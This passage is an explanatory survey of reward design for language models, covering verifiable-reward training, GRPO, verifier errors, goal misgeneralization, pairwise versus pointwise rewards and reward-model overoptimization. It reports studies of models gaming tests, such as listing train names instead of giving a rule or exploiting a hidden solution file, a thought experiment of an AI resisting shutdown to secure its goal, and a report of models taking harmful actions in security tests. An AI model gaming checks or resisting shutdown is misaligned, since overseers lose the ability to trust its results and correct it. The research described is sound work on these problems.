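*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, gave this last approach its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a success test:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if reply } y \text{ to prompt } x \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

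The developers set $\alpha$ to 10 and used about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions with constraints that a program could check.

The formula for the target of KL-penalised training becomes very simple here. If the reference model passes the test with probability $p$, the best policy passes with probability $p^*$, where

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{\alpha/\beta}$$

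With a reward of 1 and $\beta = 0.2$, a 20% pass rate becomes 97%. The final 8-billion-parameter Tulu model used $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0.05$, so its target almost never fails. Every passing reply gets the same boost, so passing replies keep their relative proportions. The target is roughly the reference model with its failing replies removed. Any replies that the test wrongly accepts also remain.

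Most RLVR systems train with GRPO, which takes each reply's reward, subtracts the average for a group of replies to the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation. If two replies out of eight pass, each gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight pass, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Training on a problem therefore stops once the model solves it reliably, whereas a reward model nearly always gives eight replies different scores, so training continues. The drawback is that the model also learns nothing from a problem when all eight replies fail.

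According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), exact tests save developers from having to collect human comparisons or train a reward model. Many also expected them to be hard to cheat. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its rule-based checks as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation" in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

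The Tulu results support using tests where they are exact. Adding a reward model's score to the test made the results noisier. RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%. But the average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and the safety average fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Some runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K while getting worse at other things, and average scores usually fell as models moved further from the reference model. *Tulu 3* calls this overoptimization. It can happen even when the answer key is entirely correct, because the test checks only the answer.

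### Why painting one car can take unlimited effort

The GreaterWrong wiki page *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But the AI can never be certain that it has succeeded, because the paint might peel or the camera might be faulty. Like the assistant that kept recounting its words, it gains from any plan that makes success more likely.

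Suppose that each extra safeguard cuts the remaining chance of failure to a tenth.

| Safeguards | Chance that a car is pink | Gain from the last safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.009 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 0.00009 |

The gains in the chance of success shrink quickly but never reach zero, and the goal includes no penalty for pursuing them. The AI therefore does better by painting a thousand spare cars, or by preventing anyone from switching it off before it has checked the paint, if doing so makes success any more likely. GreaterWrong points out that if there is always another plan that uses slightly more energy and is slightly more likely to succeed, the AI will use all the energy it can get.

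A penalty for effort changes this. If each safeguard carries a penalty of 0.001, the first is worth adding and the second isn't, so the AI stops at 99.9%. The limit comes from the penalty, and the goal is unchanged. Brown and Young's penalty of 0.1 per move works this way. Moves are the only thing an agent can use up in a maze, but an AI in the wider world could use up money, electricity or other people's time, and a designer would have to set a penalty for each. Penalizing side effects can also backfire, because the AI may go to great lengths to reduce them to zero. A satisficing AI, which would accept any plan above a set probability of success, could put in less effort but wouldn't have to.

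The argument depends on the system choosing plans by their probability of success and having further ways to raise that probability. A language model answering one mathematics problem can do little to raise it except think for longer. But an early version of DeepSeek's model, trained with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting, wrote longer and longer replies as training continued. The added length was useful, but it was a change in the direction one would expect from the argument.

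RLVR itself puts little pressure on a model to improve once it almost always succeeds. At a 99% success rate, about 8% of groups of eight replies contain a failure to learn from, and at 99.9% fewer than 1% do. The worry is therefore greater for a system that plans and works out for itself how to make success more certain. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that some of its Claude models had behaved recklessly in security tests, taking harmful actions in pursuit of their assigned tasks.

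### Random errors and errors a model can learn

Tests of whether a goal was reached sometimes reject correct replies (false negatives) or accept incorrect ones (false positives). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these errors. Rule-based mathematics checkers are nearly always right when they accept an answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, for example because they don't treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. Language-model judges more often accept incorrect replies, and some have approved a reply consisting of a single colon.

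If the errors are random, a little algebra shows why training can survive them. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that the test accepts a wrong reply and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a right one. The average reward is $1-\rho^-$ for right replies and $\rho^+$ for wrong ones, so the gap is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A test that accepts 80% of good summaries and 10% of bad ones has a gap $J$ of 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect test. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so as long as $J$ is positive, the model should still learn to write good summaries, though more slowly.

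Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on short programming exercises with an 8-billion-parameter model. For each group of replies, they made a new random draw and, with a fixed probability, reversed all of the group's test results. When the chance of reversal was 20% or less, the model's later scores stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% it reached without reversals. At 30% it lost 2 points, and at 40% it lost much more. These estimates are rough, since the data at 20% are compatible with a loss of 2.9 points.

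The kind of noise matters as well as the amount. Reversing only 10% of the results for individual replies lowered the model's best score from 90.0% to 86.4%. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language-model judge that predicted the test results, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one.

A model can learn from a test's errors if they follow a pattern, but not if they are random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such patterns in a test for arithmetic problems. When the test rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model dropped the format and learned arithmetic almost as well as with a correct test. When the test accepted any reply that contained a chosen keyword, it did lasting harm, the extent of which depended on the keyword. With "Certainly", the model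 learned to open with that word and still solved most of the problems correctly. With "python", it wrote imitation code followed by an invented output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct test.

The developers could not have predicted this failure from the test's initial error rate. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the test accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because the model learned to produce more of the kind of wrong answer that the test accepted.

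### Leaky tests and a general trick

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines errors that nobody had planted. MBPP, a public collection of short Python exercises, comes with about three tests per exercise, and a later project added about 105 more for each. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 exercises, rewarding it in some runs for passing the original tests and in others for passing the extra ones. There were five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests. Zhang had registered the main comparison in advance, including how large a difference would count as harmful.

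The leaky original tests badly inflated the reward but did little damage to the model. Models trained on them earned 8.37 percentage points more reward, but scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out exercises when both groups were graded with the extra tests. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set.

The reward did go to bad code, though. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems such as faulty extra tests or invalid inputs. But the model didn't learn to write more programs that failed the extra tests. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, close to the 15.3% among the untrained model's passing programs. This is roughly what one would expect if training reinforces right and wrong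 programs equally when they pass. The result is reassuring for small models and short runs, and Zhang doesn't claim that it applies beyond them.

A loophole in the test did more harm in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). Models read descriptions of trains heading east and west and had to give a rule that explained the difference, such as "trains with a red car go east". The test checked only whether the rule gave each train the right direction, and some models just listed the trains that go east. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and tested the same answers again, since a real rule would still work but a list of names would fail.

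They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the original test and one with the renaming test. With the original test, the scores on the two tests separated after about 250 steps, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming test, the gap stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that the weak test caused the cheating, at least for this model and this type of puzzle.

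Helff and colleagues also compared released models, which is weaker evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano used a shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, while models without RLVR never did. But the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and OLMo-3 32B, an open model trained with RLVR, took no shortcuts. A later version with more RLVR took 13 shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles.

The two studies are consistent because they differ in whether a single trick works on every problem. Listing the trains passes every puzzle, so a model that discovers this trick can keep using it. But the wrong programs that pass MBPP's tests contain different errors. On the exercise type that gave wrong programs the most reward, all 55 that Zhang examined were different. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a test errs than on whether the model can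 find the error and reproduce it.

Shortcuts are also more common on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) hid shortcuts in text games, such as a file containing the solution. Across 12 models, an average of 17.2% of runs used one, and the rate mostly rose with difficulty. Explicitly forbidding hacks made them less common but didn't eliminate them. The rise with difficulty is unsurprising under a success test, which rewards honest and dishonest wins equally. If a win earns a reward of 1, a sure shortcut adds only 0.05 to the expected reward when honest play wins 95% of the time, but 0.9 when honest play wins 10% of the time.

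### Checking the test before training

Usually nobody can measure the gap between a reply's reward and its true value, but Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can. A model has to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that mattered. Each request has ten features, and only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision. The true score, at most 1, is high when the explanation cites the relevant features and leaves out the rest.

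The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on the exact score and on seven types of degraded score. The model's starting score was 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

| Score used in training | Its flaw | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Accepts needless extra features if the cited set settles the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
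| Recall only | Checks for the needed features but ignores extra ones | 0.692 |
| Noise (15%) | Randomly misreads which features the model cited | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | May misread the explanation | 0.865 |

Training on the sufficiency score taught the model to pad its explanations with unnecessary features. One explanation cited eight features when only three determined the decision. The model's explanations scored 0.940 on the flawed measure, while their true score fell to 0.667.

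The outcome-only score is closest to an ordinary success test. The model already made the right decision almost every time, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps, and its reasons didn't improve. It had reached the named end state, which didn't include good reasons.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each flawed score rated the worse of two explanations higher. The rate was 50.4% for outcome only (about the same as chance), 20.8% for sufficiency, and 3.0% for coarse categories, which did little harm. They also found that, at the same error rate, overly generous scores did more damage. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that wrongly accepted answers were worse than wrongly rejected ones, and suggests that a test of uncertain accuracy should err toward strictness.

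The amount of harm to expect is less clear. The sufficiency score did damage in all ten runs with a second implementation, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. None of the explanations tested accounted for the difference. The check is therefore more useful for choosing between tests than for predicting how bad the result will be.

### A different goal that passes the same test

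A system trained against a correct test can still learn the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralization, a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that only happened to match the named one in training. In the classic case, an agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Langosco and colleagues with demonstrating this kind of failure in 2022.

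*Institutional AI* (2026) describes two more of the early examples. In one, agents learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right of a maze. When researchers moved the cheese, the agents ignored it and walked skilfully to the upper right. In the other, agents needed keys to open chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the ratio was reversed, the agents still collected every key.

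This differs from reward hacking. A list of train names exploits a flaw in the test, whereas the cheese test was correct and the agents passed it as intended. They would have failed it in the new mazes, but they were never trained there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates levels where the intended goal and its stand-in lead to the same behaviour from levels where they diverge. In its two cheese tasks, every training method did well on the levels where the goals agreed, so those scores, like the coin agent's, didn't show which goal an agent had learned. As a remedy, the paper studies training more on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, since the two goals often diverge there. This can only work if developers have levels where the goals diverge to train on.

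Brown and Young used a maze experiment to study in more detail what agents learn from a named goal. They trained 108 agents, some to find one object and others to find one object and then a different one. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, some with colours and shapes the agent had never seen. The researchers fitted one score per object with the Bradley-Terry formula, and could then predict which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the held-out pairs. Although each stage of training named only one end state, the agents learned something close to a ranking of the objects.

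Shape usually affected these rankings more than colour. Agents trained on a second object also kept some of their attraction to features of the first, even when those features no longer earned reward. If the two objects shared a feature, swapping the order of training could change the agent's final preference. These are small networks in toy mazes, but developers also train language models in several stages, so replacing one named goal with another may not remove the first.

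## Comparisons against absolute scores on the same task

RLHF and training with success tests differ in several ways, including what the developers want, who judges the output, and how the judgment becomes a number. Some studies instead keep the task fixed and vary only the form of the signal. An absolute (or pointwise) signal rates each output on its own, while a relative (or pairwise) signal compares outputs for the same prompt.

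### Errors that cancel

Suppose people rate summaries out of 10. A rating depends on the summary, but it may also depend on the document, because a rater who is bored by a long report may mark every summary of it down. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, write the reward for summary $y$ of document $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = f(x,y) + b(x)$$

where $b$ is the same for every summary of a document. Only $f$ matters for choosing between them. The researchers compare two ways of fitting an estimate $\hat f$ to the same ratings. Value regression fits the ratings themselves, by minimising the average of

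$$\big(\hat f(x,y) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Value difference regression fits the gaps between ratings of two summaries $y$ and $y'$ of the same document, by minimising the average of

$$\Big(\big[\hat f(x,y) - \hat f(x,y')\big] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\Big)^2$$

Both ratings include $b(x)$, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The difference still shows how much higher one summary was rated, which is more information than just knowing which summary is better.

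Here is an example with two documents, where the only feature of a summary is how many facts it contains.

| Document | Facts in the summary | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Memo | 1 | 8 |
| Memo | 2 | 9 |
| Long report | 4 | 3 |
| Long report | 5 | 4 |

An extra fact adds 1 point in both documents, but the raters were much harsher on the long report ($b$ is 7 for the memo and −1 for the report). The best straight line through all four ratings falls by 1.4 points per fact, so a system trained on it would leave facts out. The differences within each document, $9-8$ and $4-3$, both give the correct value of 1.

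Differencing has a cost, though. Suppose each rating also contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. A difference contains two such errors, and the method ignores everything that could be learned by comparing summaries across documents. Its estimate of what a fact is worth has a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.32 for the straight line. If $g$ is the gap in $b$ between the two documents, the expected squared errors are

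$$\text{ratings: } 0.1 + 0.09\,g^2, \qquad \text{differences: } 1$$

Fitting the ratings is therefore better only when the gap is below about 3.2 points. The gap in the table is 8 points, so fitting the differences is better there.

Lee and colleagues prove error bounds that show the same trade-off for linear models in general, where $\hat f$ is a weighted sum of features. Differencing removes the bias from $b$, but it can have higher variance when summaries of the same document rarely differ in the features that matter, so neither method is always more accurate. If the learner instead picks from a finite list of candidate functions, only the bound for fitting the ratings has an error term for $b$.

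Their simulations fit this account. With no prompt-only error and few informative comparisons, fitting the ratings led to better choices. As the prompt-only error grew, differencing became the better method. They also tested linear scorers on replies from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using ratings from three existing reward models. Once each training prompt had at least 64 rated replies, differencing chose better replies with all three. With 512 replies per prompt, it reduced the shortfall from the best available reply by between 9.7% and 24.0%. Few developers could pay people for 64 ratings per prompt, but a reward model can supply them cheaply.

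Prompt-level effects can be large in practice. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score replies to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. About 74% of the variance in its scores was between prompts. The scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scoring of four replies achieved 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have achieved over a random pick. Much of the variation between prompts may be real, since the reference scores varied in a similar way, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two replies to the same prompt.

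### How GRPO makes every score relative

An absolute score can still produce a relative training signal. GRPO, which most systems trained with success tests use, works this way. In a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt, output $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s_R}, \qquad \bar R = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, $\bar R$ the group's average reward and $s_R$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less so. Subtracting the mean removes $b(x)$ completely, so a generous or harsh score for the whole group has no effect.

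Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. Four images with scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 produce the same advantages, although a difference of 0.001 may be noise.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, attribute reward hacking in image generators to dividing by the standard deviation of the reward scores. Reward models often give similar images almost the same score, so the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it gives trivial differences a large effect on training. The researchers call this an "illusory advantage". When they trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on scores from the reward model HPSv2, the scores kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated from around step 160. When they used another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted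 towards an unnaturally dark style.

Their remedy is to compare every pair of images in a group and use each image's win rate as its reward:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{1}(i \succ j)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}(i \succ j)$ is 1 if a pairwise reward model prefers image $i$ to image $j$, and 0 otherwise. The win rates then go into the same advantage formula. As a control, Wang and colleagues also computed win rates from UnifiedReward's absolute scores. They measured how well the images followed their prompts on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts.

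| Reward used in training | UniGenBench score |
|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from a pairwise reward model | 69.46 |

The full method beat training on scores by 5.84 percentage points. Turning the same scores into win rates added only 0.70 points, and the other 5.14 came with the switch to a different reward model that takes both images as input. The benchmark result is therefore mostly evidence for the pairwise model. The win-rate control is better evidence about reward hacking, because it substantially reduced the dark drift without changing the reward model, though the evidence for that reduction is mainly visual.

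Illusory advantage doesn't fully explain why the control helped, because win rates, like raw scores, are divided by their standard deviation. Four images in a strict order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which normalize to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 however small the gaps between the original scores were. If the original scores were evenly spaced, switching to win rates doesn't change the normalized values.

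Win rates limit the effect of outliers, such as the last score in a group of images scored 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.740, which a quirk of the reward model may have inflated.

| Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | −0.64 | −1.34 |
| 0.701 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| 0.702 | −0.52 | 0.45 |
| 0.740 | 1.73 | 1.34 |

Training on scores reinforces only the outlier image, while training on win rates gives the outlier a smaller advantage and also reinforces the runner-up somewhat. This could explain the milder drift, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it separately.

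The pairwise method also tolerated some noise. Reversing 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random lowered the benchmark score only to 67.92. The extra comparisons raised the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step for groups of eight images, and from 5 to 22 seconds for groups of sixteen.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a more closely matched test of pairwise and pointwise reward models in *ReinDriveGen*, which trains a video generator to show rare driving events, such as a car spinning or rolling over. Both models used the same frozen image encoder, but the pointwise model scored each picture of a vehicle separately, while the pairwise model took two pictures together. On held-out pairs, the pairwise model picked the better picture 95% of the time and the pointwise model 91%. After 200 training steps, the generator trained with the pairwise reward also produced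 more realistic vehicles, while the pointwise reward sometimes led to visible artefacts.

Even this test put the pointwise model at a disadvantage. Its scores had to lie between 0 and 1, so two pictures could never be more than 1 point apart. Under the Bradley-Terry formula used to train it, a gap of 1 means the higher-scoring picture has a 73% chance of being preferred, so the model could not predict a higher chance even when the difference was obvious.

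### When any win earns the same reward

A win rate ignores how large each win was. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) found that this can be harmful, although the work involved training a judge, not a system that the judge would score. The judge is a language model that writes criteria for a reply and then gives the reply an absolute score. They trained it on pairs of replies in which one was known to be preferred.

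The judge scores each reply in a pair several times. A score $s$ for the preferred reply earns

$$R = \begin{cases} h(s - \bar s_{\text{rejected}}) & \text{if } s > \bar s_{\text{rejected}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar s_{\text{rejected}}$ is the average score of the rejected reply and $h$ sets the reward for each winning margin. Scores for the rejected reply earn reward in the same way for falling below the preferred reply's average. (A separate penalty covers badly formatted output.)

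In one version, $h$ was 1.3 for any winning margin. In another, it was 1.2 for margins of up to 2 points and 1.4 for larger ones. With the constant reward, the performance of the 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training. Jian and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking. They say the judge could rely on shortcuts because a narrow win earned the full reward, and its margins shrank until noise could easily reverse them. The graded reward prevented the collapse.

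A difference of 0.2 could matter so much because Jian and colleagues also trained with GRPO. When every score in a group is on the correct side, a constant reward gives them all an advantage of 0, so training doesn't push the judge towards wider margins. If half of the scores earn 1.2 and half earn 1.4, their advantages are −1 and +1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies meaningless gaps between images, would magnify a useful difference here.

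The two results are compatible if the size of a score gap is informative in one case and mostly noise in the other. A developer could check this before training by testing whether human preferences are more reliable when the gap is larger. If they aren't, keeping only the order loses little information.

### Which judgments are easier to distract?

Language models now do much of the judging, so the choice between comparisons and scores also depends on how these models make mistakes. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant features sway comparisons more than absolute ratings, using four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges. They recorded which of two replies a judge preferred, then instructed another model to make the losing reply sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its factual content. The rewriting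 reversed about 35% of preferences when the judge compared the replies directly and 9% when it rated each one from 1 to 7.

Many of these questions have no single best answer, so a reversal is not always a mistake. Ratings might also look robust just because they are coarse. If a judge gave every reply a 6, distracting features would never change its ratings, but the ratings would be useless for telling replies apart. Tripathi and colleagues addressed both problems with a second set of tasks, where a program could check whether replies followed three formatting instructions. When one reply broke an instruction but sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, while ratings still identified the better reply about as often as before. This is good evidence that ratings are safer when the judge has a definite requirement to check.

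On the same tasks, when two replies both followed every instruction, their absolute scores tied 85% to 93% of the time. In direct comparisons, the judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, even though the prompt offered that option.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found something similar in a small study of two OpenAI models used as judges on 29 tasks. The judges' average scores for the two replies differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet they picked winners in direct comparisons. When Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times, an average of 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the same judge's majority verdict. One judge also favoured whichever reply came first.

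But a tie between ratings can hide a real difference. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs both by separate scores and by direct comparison. The scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, and the comparisons tied on 3.9%. Choosing by score captured 21.1% of the possible gain over a random pick, while choosing by comparison captured 61.2%. When the scores tied but the reference labels did not, the comparisons matched the labels 78.5% of the time. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for judges of a simulated lander. The stronger of its two judges ranked outcomes better than the weaker one but scored them worse, because it gave so many outcomes either 0 or 9.

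Comparisons seem to amplify small differences between replies, whether or not they matter. This helps when a coarse scale would hide a difference in quality, but it does harm when the replies are equally good and differ only in tone.

Absolute ratings also have weaknesses. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that when judges choose a score from a written list, the position of each option influences their choice. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) finds comparisons harder than absolute scores to manipulate with deliberate attacks, the opposite of what Tripathi and colleagues found for changes of style. Accounting for the amount of text each method uses can also change which method does better. Comparing four replies with one another takes six comparisons, and full pairwise judging did worse than scoring when Landesberg made this adjustment.

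### Relative scores and end states

A developer can use either comparisons or absolute scores for both directional objectives and target end states, so these results don't show which kind of objective works better.

| Objective | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| End state: five facts in under 100 words | 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail | The same result minus the group's pass rate |
| Directional: the more informative, the better | A reward model's score | Share of the other summaries in the group that it beats |

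The test for five facts still has an end state after GRPO makes its scores relative, because a group in which every summary passes provides no further training signal. A win rate has no such end state as long as the judge keeps picking winners, since even a group of eight excellent summaries has a best and a worst.

A win rate also can't show how good the outputs have become. If there are no ties, the win rates in a group always average 50%, whether the outputs are good or bad. Zhang and colleagues point out that their rewards can't be compared between groups. To track progress, they compared new videos with ones the generator made before reinforcement learning.

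The evidence so far covers a narrow range of systems. Lee and colleagues note that in the early RLHF experiments on Atari games, neither comparisons nor scores consistently did better. The clearest recent gains from training on comparisons are in image and video generation. Most of the evidence on text concerns judges rather than the assistants that developers might train with them. None of these experiments tested whether a system would accept being shut down or adapt when people's values changed.

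For the summariser, the main practical risk is that comparisons accidentally remove the end state. Suppose a developer asks a language model to judge which of two summaries better meets the five-fact goal. If both pass, the judge will probably still pick a winner, perhaps the one that sounds more confident. Training would then keep pushing the summariser towards confident-sounding summaries after it had met the goal. The developer could remove that pressure by first testing whether each summary passes, and recording a tie when both do.

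## Deciding how far to optimise an imperfect reward

Recording a tie when both summaries pass only works if developers can write down what counts as passing. For qualities such as clarity and tone they usually can't, so they train on a learned reward that has no threshold for "good enough", and someone has to decide when to stop optimising. Finding the point where further optimisation makes outputs worse, as Stiennon and colleagues did with human labellers, is expensive because people have to judge many outputs at many stages of training.

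### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by letting a large reward model stand in for people. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the truth. The experiment ran as follows:

1. A language model wrote pairs of replies to a wide range of instructions.
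2. The gold model marked the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the preferred one, which produced 100,000 comparisons.
3. The researchers trained proxy reward models on 90% of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored its replies with both the proxy and the gold model.

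The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. To describe the curve, the researchers measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$. The gold score then followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

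for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively. Both scores start from 0, the average for the untrained policy. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting each curve to data, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ reflects how useful the proxy is at first and $\beta$ how quickly it goes wrong. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where it still held. That is better evidence than a good fit to old data.

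### Where the gold reward peaks

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, this gives $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, and for reinforcement learning $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d = 0$. Solving for $d$ and substituting back gives

$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \quad R^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \quad R^*_{\text{RL}} = \beta\, d^*_{\text{RL}}$$

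As an illustration, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning.

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 7.4 | 55 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
| 20.1 | 403 | out of reach | 0 |

With these values, best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 samples per reply, and losing the whole gain would take nearly 200 billion samples. Sixteen samples give 79% of the best possible gain. Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way, because each update starts from the last one and the policy can keep changing.

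The formula for reinforcement learning also shows how much gain is lost by stopping too early or too late. Whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, stopping at half the peak's KL divergence keeps 95% of the maximum gain, and stopping at twice the peak's divergence keeps 92%. Stopping at a quarter of the peak's divergence still keeps 85%, but stopping at four times keeps only 61%, and at about 7.4 times the gain is zero. A developer who is unsure where the peak is should therefore stop early.

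The location of the peak is usually uncertain because it is very sensitive to $\beta$. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 106. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed in reinforcement learning. Proxies of any size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

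At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores than policies trained without one, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning reaches a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

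Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in quality. Suppose that quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. A reply that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better in quality, so higher-scoring replies are still better on average. For quality to fall, the error has to get worse as the policy moves away from the replies that the proxy learned from. The researchers give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

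The main weakness of this design is the gold model. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the labels and what people really want.

### Direct methods overshoot too

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used Reddit summaries to test whether this makes the methods safer. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (which stops pushing two summaries apart once the gap between them reaches a set margin). They tried seven penalty strengths for each and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries.

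Win rates rose and then fell with all three methods. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually performed best within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the evidence for a rise and fall is much stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithm.

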